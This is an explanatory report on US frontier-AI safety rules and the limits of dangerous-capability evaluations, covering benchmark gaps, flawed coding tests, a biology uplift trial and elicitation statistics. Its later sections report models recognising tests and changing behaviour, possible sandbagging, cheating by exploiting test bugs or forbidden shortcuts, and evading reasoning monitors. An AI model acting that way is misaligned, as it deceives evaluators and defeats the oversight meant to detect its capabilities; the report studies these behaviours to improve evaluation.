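*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), METR's guide for staff at AI companies, explains the duties under California's SB 53. The law covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also assess and manage four kinds of catastrophic risk: help with weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks, serious crimes that an AI system commits on its own, and systems that escape human control.

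Each large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses these risks, and must follow it. Each violation can cost the developer up to $1 million. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It also sends California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of risk from models it uses internally, normally every three months.

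SB 53 has no counterpart to the EU's Appendix 3. Kodama and Chen's guide lists only the EU's requirements in its section on model evaluation standards. California lets developers choose their own methods and penalizes them for departing from what they published. This lets a company improve its tests without waiting for the legislature. But because vague commitments are hard to violate, it also gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise little.

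Developers also face fines under the law for false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the law protects employees in California from retaliation if they report a breach of the published framework. An engineer who learns that the company skipped a promised test, for example, can tell the authorities. These provisions make it harder to hide a poor assessment, but they don't help if the company honestly carries out a weak test.

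SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, which provide evidence from outside the tests. They must report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model deceptively subverting its developer's controls, except in a test designed to provoke that behaviour. New York will set a 72-hour deadline and require more detailed frameworks than California does.

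The federal government has tried to limit state regulation of AI. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked for a legislative proposal that would override many of them. A leaked draft of the order cited California's AI laws as a potential conflict with federal policy, but the final version mentioned only a Colorado ban on algorithmic discrimination, according to *White House Executive Order* (Payne, 2025).

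### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary, though AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that Trump called it "morally binding". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord's three main elements as internal controls, audits and board oversight.

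The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as areas to watch, and agreed to prevent models from hacking other systems. An internal team checks these controls, an external auditor or evaluator assesses them independently, and a board committee receives the reports.

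The signatories said they would meet to establish standards, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that they did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method. The auditor checks whether controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A company could pass with a badly chosen biology test if its staff ran the test as planned.

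Administration officials met the companies on 3 December 2026 and set dates, which CNA (2026) reported from a White House statement:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for the controls, and each "will aim to" have its independent board committee meet to review compliance.

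So the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards. Biden's order also made reports due before guidance. An auditor can do useful work in that month, such as finding out which controls exist, but will have no agreed minimum to judge them against.

Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told AP that he doubted it was wise to put "so much faith in self-policing". AP also noted that the companies were already taking some of the promised steps or had committed to them before. Sixteen companies had made voluntary commitments to Biden's White House by July 2024. But the new accord adds board oversight and dates that outsiders can check.

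| Instrument | What it demands of an evaluation | Who chooses the method | Does it bind developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Report red-team results under NIST guidance; until then, report any existing results on four subjects | NIST was meant to guide it; developers chose in practice | Yes, through the Commerce Department, until January 2025 |
| Executive Order 14409 (2026) | Allow a classified test of cyber capabilities, with up to 30 days of early access | The NSA and other agencies, in secret | No |
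| SB 53, California | Publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise the results | The developer | Yes, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York | Much the same, with a more detailed framework | The developer | Yes, from 1 January 2027 |
| White House accord (2026) | Monitor capabilities and alignment; have an outsider check that the controls work as intended | Each company, until the signatories agree on standards | No |

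Congress had not turned any of this into a federal duty by the end of November 2026. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to make safety standards and independent testing mandatory (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). In the House, Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Her new version would override only state laws that are less strict, expand incident reporting, and require audits where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the bill with her, had not yet agreed to the changes.

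## Do the tests measure the dangers the duties name?

The EU's Code and California's SB 53 name much the same dangers but prescribe no test for any of them, so a developer might comply by using tests that have little to do with those dangers. Outsiders can't easily tell how often this happens, because developers keep many of their dangerous-capability tests private. Researchers have therefore started by studying the public tests.

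### What the popular question sets leave out

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) searched the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google for the benchmarks (standard question sets) that these companies commonly report. They selected five and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of difficult questions written by experts. The six sets contain 194,955 questions, more than half of them from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. They then used a language model to sort every question by the 13 capabilities and nine tendencies that the Code lists as relevant to systemic risk. One question could fall into several categories.

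| What the questions test | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (to present false information as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Lack of reliability | 36,258 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving people | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
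| Automated AI research | 0 |

Even the risks with many questions are tested less well than the counts suggest. MMLU supplies most of the questions on hallucination, but only because the study counted a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. Most of the 813 questions on misalignment with human intent test knowledge of ethical theories, which a model can have without acting on any of them.

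Prandi and colleagues also estimated coverage for each of the Code's four fixed risks: 88.2% for harmful manipulation, 1.7% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, 0.8% for cyberattacks and 0.4% for loss of control. The manipulation figure is high because it includes every question on hallucination and bias. Only 17 of the 3,396 questions counted toward the weapons figure are about such weapons. Nearly all the others test "lawlessness" or a general tendency to use capabilities harmfully.

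Using a model to label the questions is an obvious weakness. Prandi and colleagues had experts label 597 questions and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because its labels agreed best with theirs. Its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies. But if the model's own counts are roughly right, a sample of that size most likely contained no questions on cyberattacks or weapons, so the experts had little opportunity to check its labels in the rare categories that matter most here. Some of its labels also look wrong. It put 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam under the tendency to use capabilities harmfully, and exactly as many under hallucination.

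The main finding holds despite these problems. Even if the judge had missed nine out of ten cyber questions, the true number would be about 310, or 0.16% of the total. The zeros are also unsurprising for exam questions, since no multiple-choice answer can show whether a model can copy itself to another computer. Evaluators need agent tasks to test that, and adding more questions to MMLU would not help.

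Developers can fairly reply that they don't use MMLU to assess bioweapons risk. The survey behind *Bench-2-CoP* found that OpenAI and Anthropic use tests from SecureBio, but the six sets include neither those tests nor any coding tests, although coding skill is relevant to automated AI research. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies commission specialised and often confidential evaluations, but respond that this work is not part of any standardised system of public accountability. That is a good point about what the public can check, but a weaker one about compliance, because the Code requires developers to send the AI Office all evaluation results relevant to the risks, including private ones.

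The study shows that a developer could not meet its EU duties with popular benchmarks alone, though not that any developer has tried to. The gap could still be a problem for the Code's exemption from external evaluation for "similarly safe" models, which depends partly on lightweight benchmarks. A model could match its predecessor on all six benchmark sets and still be much better at evading oversight. The AI Office would have to insist that the benchmarks be relevant to the risk.

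### Vague definitions and faulty questions

A question set can cover the right subject and still measure it badly. *Measuring what Matters*, a review led by Andrew Bean of the University of Oxford, examined 445 benchmark articles from six leading conferences. Its 29 expert reviewers found that 78.2% of the articles defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were for concepts, such as "harmlessness", that have competing definitions or no clear one. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

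Many benchmark designers had also used questions because they were easy to obtain. The review gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers. A virology test set assembled from convenient sources could have the same defect if those sources cover some stages of the work in detail and skip others.

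*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, distinguishes several kinds of evidence for construct validity. Content validity concerns whether the tasks cover the whole domain, and predictive validity concerns whether scores support claims about later behaviour. A virology set could produce the same score every time and still have neither. The survey also warns against reading too much into the 16% figure, because a reported difference between two models may be real even when missing statistics leave it poorly supported.

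The review's percentages are approximate, because most articles had one main reviewer and agreement was only moderate on the 46 articles that two people reviewed. The review also covers conference papers up to 2024 and excludes tests that companies released without peer review, so it can't establish that developers' own danger tests are equally weak. Audits of two coding benchmarks offer more direct evidence, since OpenAI built one of them and tied it to its safety framework.

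The benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real open-source software. A model has to repair a fault, and its code must then pass tests the model hasn't seen. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) described the ability to complete software engineering tasks autonomously as a key component of the company's "Medium" risk level for model autonomy. OpenAI had experts review 1,699 candidate problems, three experts to each, and remove those with defects.

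SWE-bench Verified still had many defects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found material flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the task description didn't mention. One test required a function called "get_annotation", which wasn't in the description, so a model could repair the fault correctly and still fail.

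The 59.4% applies only to the problems the auditors examined, all of which a model had failed to solve. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. That is a minimum, because the auditors did not examine the other 362.

OpenAI also found that three models from three companies could reproduce details of some problems or solutions from memory. Gemini 3 Flash Preview produced both the task description and the fix from only a problem's identification number. This contamination raises scores, while overly strict tests lower them, and the two errors don't necessarily cancel out. The strict tests are the greater worry for a safety decision because they could make a model score below a risk level it has actually reached.

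OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, adopted it partly to "ground AI safety discussions" (*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*). OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI put the share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

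The best models had by then reached a pass rate of 80.3%, or 587 tasks. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, only about 512 are sound, so a model with that pass rate must have passed at least 75 broken ones. Some tests accepted incomplete repairs, which may explain part of this, and copying may explain some of it too. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

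OpenAI has a commercial interest in these audits. The Decoder points out that a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better, so retiring it may suit a market leader. But OpenAI published examples that others can check, and it had to retract its own advice.

The audits are partly good news, because they show that developers can find bad questions and abandon a bad test. OpenAI adds that better models now make such flaws easier to detect. But SWE-bench Verified had been widely used for 18 months before OpenAI abandoned it, long enough for a developer to have released several models based on its scores. Coding benchmarks are also unusually easy to audit because anyone can read the problems. A private set of biology questions is better protected against contamination, but few people can check it for mistakes.

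Esposito and Zhang (2026), in their working paper *The Benchmark Ceiling*, suggest a compromise in which the questions stay secret, the procedures are public and an independent party is in charge. They model how a fixed benchmark loses value. A question of difficulty θ separates models of capability c to the degree φ(θ − c) × (1 − z), where φ is greatest when difficulty matches capability, and z, between 0 and 1, is the question's exposure to leaks or to developers optimising for it. As models improve, c exceeds the difficulty of most questions, and only the hardest remain informative.

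This is a theoretical model of telling strong models apart. To meet a legal duty, a developer usually needs to know only whether a model has crossed a threshold, which is simpler. An old test can still show that for weaker models. But once most leading models pass it, developers can no longer use it to argue that a new one is safe, and they need a harder test or a different kind of evidence.

### From a biology score to a virus

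Even if a virology question set had no faulty questions and covered the whole subject, a high score on it would not show that someone could use the model to make a virus. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the largest public one of its kind, tested part of this directly. Novices with access to models completed the core tasks slightly less often than those with only the internet (a ratio of 0.79), a difference well within what chance could produce.

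The trial ran from late June to late August 2025. Participants used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last weeks. The researchers chose these models for their scores on biology benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. They also had the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous exchanges) switched off, so these can't explain the disappointing result.

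A model can therefore score well on benchmarks even when novices who use it get weak results. Hong and colleagues offer several explanations. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, but a novice may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer. In the cloning task, the models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and reagents. Participants who used the models requested materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

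The trial is much less informative about the size of the models' effect. If the true success rate without models was 6.6%, the trial's 95% confidence interval for the ratio (0.24 to 2.62) allows a rate with models from about 1.6% to 17%. A regulator would presumably treat those two rates very differently. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but there were so few successes that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

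Other results from the trial point towards some benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (P = 0.059), and they did so about six days earlier. The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), and that the probability of any benefit was 85.5%. They designed this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the preregistered result.

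If a developer's new model outscores nearly all human experts on the virology set, that is good evidence that it can give expert advice to somebody who asks expert questions. With that score, the developer can't call the model safe on the grounds that it lacks the knowledge. But the score doesn't show that a novice could get the advice, recognise errors in it and carry it out in the lab.

The developer could not cite the trial as proof that novices would fail with the new model, either. The trial used older models, and better advice might have helped with cloning in particular. It also provides little evidence about people with more training. None of the participants had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience, and a trained biologist would be better able to spot a wrong sequence and ask again. Real attackers would have to find their own laboratory and materials, which the researchers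 provided in the trial, but they could take longer than eight weeks and ask other people for help.

The trial also casts doubt on how well experts can identify the bottleneck. The researchers had expected cell culture to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it. Cloning and virus production were harder than experts and pilot tests had suggested. A developer that had tested its model only for help with cell culture would have missed both of these obstacles.

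Developers could fairly object that they can't run such a trial for every release. It took eight weeks, not counting recruitment and analysis, which is about twice the 20 business days that the Code gives as an appropriate minimum for evaluation. Question sets will remain necessary, but an occasional trial would show how scores relate to what people achieve, which developers now mostly have to guess. Ziosi and colleagues distinguish problems on which scientists lack consensus from those where practice lags behind accepted methods. Scientists lack consensus on how to infer a probability of harm from a score, while faulty test questions are mostly a problem of practice, and more careful work would remove many of them.

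### Making developers defend their assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart respond to this uncertainty by asking developers to state their assumptions. They write that an argument for an existing model's safety depends on at least three assumptions.

| Assumption | Misuse by people | Autonomous harm |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered every relevant way to cause harm | Possibly justifiable, though hard for attackers with state resources | Much harder, since a model may notice routes that people miss |
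| A model that fails the proxy task cannot do the dangerous one | Possibly justifiable with enough expert knowledge | No clear way to justify it |
| Evaluators have drawn out the model's capabilities adequately | Possibly justifiable if evaluators get more access than users | No clear way to justify it at present |

A low score on a proxy task, such as a virology test, is reassuring only if an attacker could not succeed with a model that fails the test. A model that knows little theory might still help an attacker by explaining laboratory videos well, and the low score would not rule that out. Separately, even a well-chosen test can mislead if evaluators have not tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities.

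Developers also use today's tests to predict what future models will do. They look for precursor capabilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, and plan to stop or add safeguards when they find them. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind this method:

- Evaluators have considered the threats relevant to the next generation of models.
- The proxy tasks are a good measure of the precursor capabilities.
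- A model can't acquire the dangerous capability without the precursor.
- Evaluators have drawn out the precursor capabilities adequately.
- Enough additional training compute separates the precursor from the danger for evaluators to notice in time.
- Evaluators are tracking everything that makes models more capable, including better data and algorithms as well as compute.
- Their forecasts are accurate.

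Of these, they consider tracking inputs among the more feasible, if developers report honestly. They see no rigorous way at present to show that precursors must come first or that the gap is large enough. A forecaster could earn trust through a good record, but none had such a record when they wrote in 2024.

Under their proposal, developers would publish these assumptions and their justifications, except where doing so would alert attackers to a new threat. They could continue developing high-risk systems only if outside reviewers judged the assumptions very likely to hold.

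The EU's Code requires a justification in the model report, but a separate list of assumptions would give reviewers something more specific to check. For example, if developers had been required to defend the assumption that their coding tests accept correct solutions, someone might have audited SWE-bench Verified before developers had relied on it for a year and a half. The list would be less useful for assumptions that nobody knows how to test, and developers might fill it with general statements.

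The mandatory halt is harder to accept, because it would treat a model with one poorly supported assumption much like a model that had shown a dangerous capability. A regulator could instead require a wider safety margin where a justification is weak, as the Code already does for weak elicitation and poor accuracy in past assessments. That seems workable for misuse, where trials with human participants can gradually show how inaccurate the proxies are. For autonomous harm, regulators have no comparable evidence for setting the margin, so Barnett and Thiergart's case for stopping is stronger.

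## Why can a low score not show that a model lacks a capability?

If a model breaks into a test network, its evaluators know that it can do so. If it fails, it may lack the skill, but it may also have needed a different prompt, better tools or more time. It may have been unlucky in a small number of attempts, or it may have held back. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one.

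A developer usually needs an upper bound on a model's capabilities. To release a model without extra biology safeguards, it has to argue that the model can't give a novice dangerous help, and much of its evidence will be tests in which the model failed to give that help.

### What ten failures prove

Suppose a model has a fixed probability p of completing a task on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent. The probability of n failures in a row is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest success rate that n failures leave open at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

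p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With ten failures in ten trials, 0.05^(1/10) is about 0.74, so the upper bound p is about 26%. A model that succeeds on one attempt in four may therefore appear unable to do the task. For larger numbers of trials, the bound is close to 3/n, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 trials.

| Trials without a success | Highest success rate still possible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
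| 1 | 95% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Evaluators often make only a few attempts per task, as in the top rows of this table. In the first year of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), its expert red-teamers usually tried each scenario only once. METR runs each task six times, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. This is reasonable for METR's purpose because it combines results from over a hundred tasks, but six failures on one task are weak evidence that the model cannot do it.

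Whether 1% is low enough depends on the danger. Somebody who can retry a cyberattack 100 times, with a 1% chance each time, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, but somebody growing a virus may need weeks for each attempt. The resources needed for testing vary too. In AISI's hardest cyber exercise, the median run by one recent model cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), so 300 runs at that price would cost about $50,000. In a laboratory trial, 300 novices using a model would be about four times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

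Evaluators also have to avoid counting refusals or software crashes as failures. Even then, 300 trials put an upper limit on the success rate only for the prompts, tools and time limits used. Any flaw in that set-up affects every trial, so repeating a poor prompt 300 times gives good evidence of how the model performs with that prompt but much weaker evidence of what it can do.

### How much a better set-up can add

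Barnett and Thiergart give an example from cybersecurity. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of flaw. Project Naptime then ran the same model with new scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps. With it, the model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when it had several. Thousands more trials with the first set-up would have made the 5% estimate more precise, but would not have shown that the model could reach 71%.

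Time limits can have a similar effect. AISI's Zero Energy exercise simulates a well-defended company network with no deliberately planted route for an attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours. If AISI had stopped every run after a day, it would have recorded most of them as failures.

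AISI stressed that even these successes show only minimum capabilities, Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports. Better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results. But successes need checking too. A misconfigured router gave the models an easier starting position than AISI had intended, and nobody was defending the network. The results therefore set a firm lower bound for this simulated network, but a less certain one for a real company's network.

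Small losses can add up when a test falls short in several ways at once. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) illustrate this in *Frontier Lag* with nine settings, such as tools, reasoning mode and choice of model. If each setting preserves 95% of a model's performance, all nine together preserve 63%. If each preserves 90%, only 39% remains. They treat the losses as independent but acknowledge that this is a simplification, because a good choice in one setting can partly make up for a bad one in another.

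*Frontier Lag*, which first appeared in May 2026, is mainly an audit of academic studies that test outdated models. Gringras and Salahshoor used a language model to pick out 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. They compared the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In the revised version of September 2026, the median gap was 10.45 points, more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about four points a year.

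The size of this gap is uncertain because most papers don't say when testing took place. In those cases, the auditors generally assumed it happened 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers in the comparison that do state a date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The assumption may exaggerate the lag, or researchers who report dates may also choose better models.

Only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on, yet about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A report that "AI fails" at a task may therefore be based on an old model with reasoning switched off.

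The audit doesn't cover developers' private tests for dangerous capabilities, and a developer assessing its next release is testing a new model. The lag matters more when developers use published research in their risk analysis, such as the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, which tested mid-2025 models.

### Models that recognise a test

The reasoning so far assumes that the model is trying to do the task. But many recent models show evaluation awareness, meaning that they recognise when they are being tested, and this can change how they behave. Evaluators worry most about sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test of dangerous capabilities. The formula above does not account for this, because a model that can do the task could still fail it 300 times in a row on purpose.

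There is good evidence that a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. The rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed thoughts about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such thoughts. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, this is stronger evidence than a correlation between awareness and good behaviour.

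*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a more tentative result. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at one task designed to tempt it. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The work took a couple of days, and the comparison covers a single task.

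But a model that is aware of being tested doesn't always look better. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers compared how well six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real uses of OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their reasoning referred to being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real uses.

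The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of this. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of those where they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warnings for a trick. The tests were only approximately matched to real uses, but the study shows why evaluators can't correct every score in the same direction.

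Models' awareness of being tested appears to be growing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internal states of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts. The figures for Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 36%, 35% and 32%. The paper points out that Anthropic gave little indication of how much these choices changed the results, or in which direction. A regulator would need to know both to adjust the results.

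These measurements all concern what models tend to do, and there is much less evidence that models hide their capabilities. In METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), evaluators judged that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming, or sandbagging, partly because an automated review of its reasoning found no sign of a plan to do so. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, worries about sandbagging because GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly lower than its predecessor on some biology tests and showed more signs of evaluation awareness. A slight drop could have many ordinary causes, such as chance or a change in training. But OpenAI also found that the model was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests, so the kind of review that helped reassure METR about GPT-5 may now be less reliable.

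### The case of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows that an evaluator can run a careful test and still not know what a model can do. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing. Task length is the time a human expert would need. METR runs the model on software tasks of different lengths, fits a curve that relates length to the probability of success, and finds the point where the curve crosses 50%.

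Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffolding. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. Sol's result depended almost entirely on how the evaluators treated these attempts (METR, 2026).

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40) |
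| Discard them | 71 hours (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. METR considers none of them a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

When a model cheats on a task, counting the attempt as a failure gives only weak evidence that it lacks the capability, because it might have completed the task honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Counting it as a failure still makes sense for a leaderboard, since the model didn't do the task. Counting it as a success could overstate the model's capability, because a model can find the answer without being able to do the work. If evaluators discard these attempts, they lose all their data on several of the long tasks that were most informative.

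Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that, with the standard method, Sol looks roughly as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable than Claude Mythos. A developer that reported only the 11.3 hours would be following an established procedure, and a reader could not tell that an equally careful evaluator could have reported 71 hours. METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a small change in wording might have produced yet another number.

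METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but the time-horizon test did little to support it. An argument from the trend is also weakest when a model suddenly does much better than expected, and evaluators are supposed to detect such jumps.

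Models from several developers cheat. On CheatBench, a test by the Center for AI Safety, the probability of cheating ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Some newer models cheat much less. The startup Gray Swan measured a rate of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*.

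Less cheating would make time horizons easier to measure, but a low cheating rate, like any other low score, cannot show that a model is unable to cheat. METR warned that if future models showed much less bad behaviour, they might have learned to evade detection. peralice's work offers slight evidence of this, since Fable 5.2 seldom cheated in environments built as traps but did exploit a flaw in an ordinary coding task.

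### When the tasks run out

Some of Sol's results were also too high for METR's test to measure reliably. Since 8 May 2026, METR has warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To locate the 50% point, evaluators need tasks that a model often fails as well as tasks it often completes. When a model completes nearly everything, they have to extend the curve beyond most of their data. The two higher estimates for Sol are well above 16 hours, as is the upper end of the interval around the lowest estimate.

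METR (2026) had already reported in March that results were becoming more sensitive to analytical choices as models reached the limits of the suite. Correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones.

*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR released an update in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, on the updated chart, GPT-6 Astra completes tasks that take a human about a work week, and that the length of task leading models can manage doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, making the tasks four times as long would delay models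 from reaching the test's ceiling by only about seven months.

### Can developers establish an upper bound another way?

Barnett and Thiergart argue that even more thorough testing can't show that a model lacks a capability, as long as evaluators judge the model by its observed behaviour. Evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything a model can do. Someone may later get the model to do what they couldn't, by adding training or scaffolding or by using it in a new way. A model that is partly competent at several of the skills a task requires might also learn what it lacks from material in its prompt.

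The strict claim that a low score cannot prove a model lacks a capability is hard to dispute, but the same is true of most empirical claims that something is absent. Regulators need to know how much a model's failure on a test should reassure them. Suppose evaluators think there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. If their tests would detect it 90% of the time, a failure by the model lowers that chance to 9%. If their tests would detect it only 30% of the time, a failure lowers it to 41%. Barnett and Thiergart's more important claim, that such failures are not *strong* evidence of absence, depends on this detection rate, which evaluators seldom know.

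The Code addresses this uncertainty mainly through safety margins, which work if a developer knows roughly how much its past assessments underestimated its models' capabilities. But better scaffolding raised GPT-4 Turbo's score fourteenfold. A developer that multiplied every score by 14 to allow for such gains would treat many harmless models as dangerous, and the multiplication would not change a score of zero.

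Margins also work only if capabilities improve gradually enough to give some warning. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, but then saw OpenAI's models go from no successes with GPT-5.6 Sol to success in every completed run with GPT-6 Astra. Barnett and Thiergart describe a worse possibility, in which one underlying improvement produces the warning sign and the dangerous capability at the same time, so that no margin based on the warning sign would help.

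Fine-tuning is a more direct way to look for hidden abilities. Evaluators train the model on examples of the dangerous task, or safe substitutes for it, which makes it harder for the model to underperform. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this might work where people can supply the examples, as with known software vulnerabilities. Fine-tuning can't systematically draw out abilities beyond what people know, because nobody can supply examples of them. In biology, it should therefore be more useful for testing whether a model can help make a known weapon than whether it could invent a new one.

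How well evaluators must draw out a model's abilities also depends on the threat they are assessing. To assess misuse, they only need to do it better than the attackers. Their greater access gives them an advantage, but they lose it if someone steals the model or the developer publishes it. To assess what a model might do on its own, they would have to be better than the model itself at finding its abilities.

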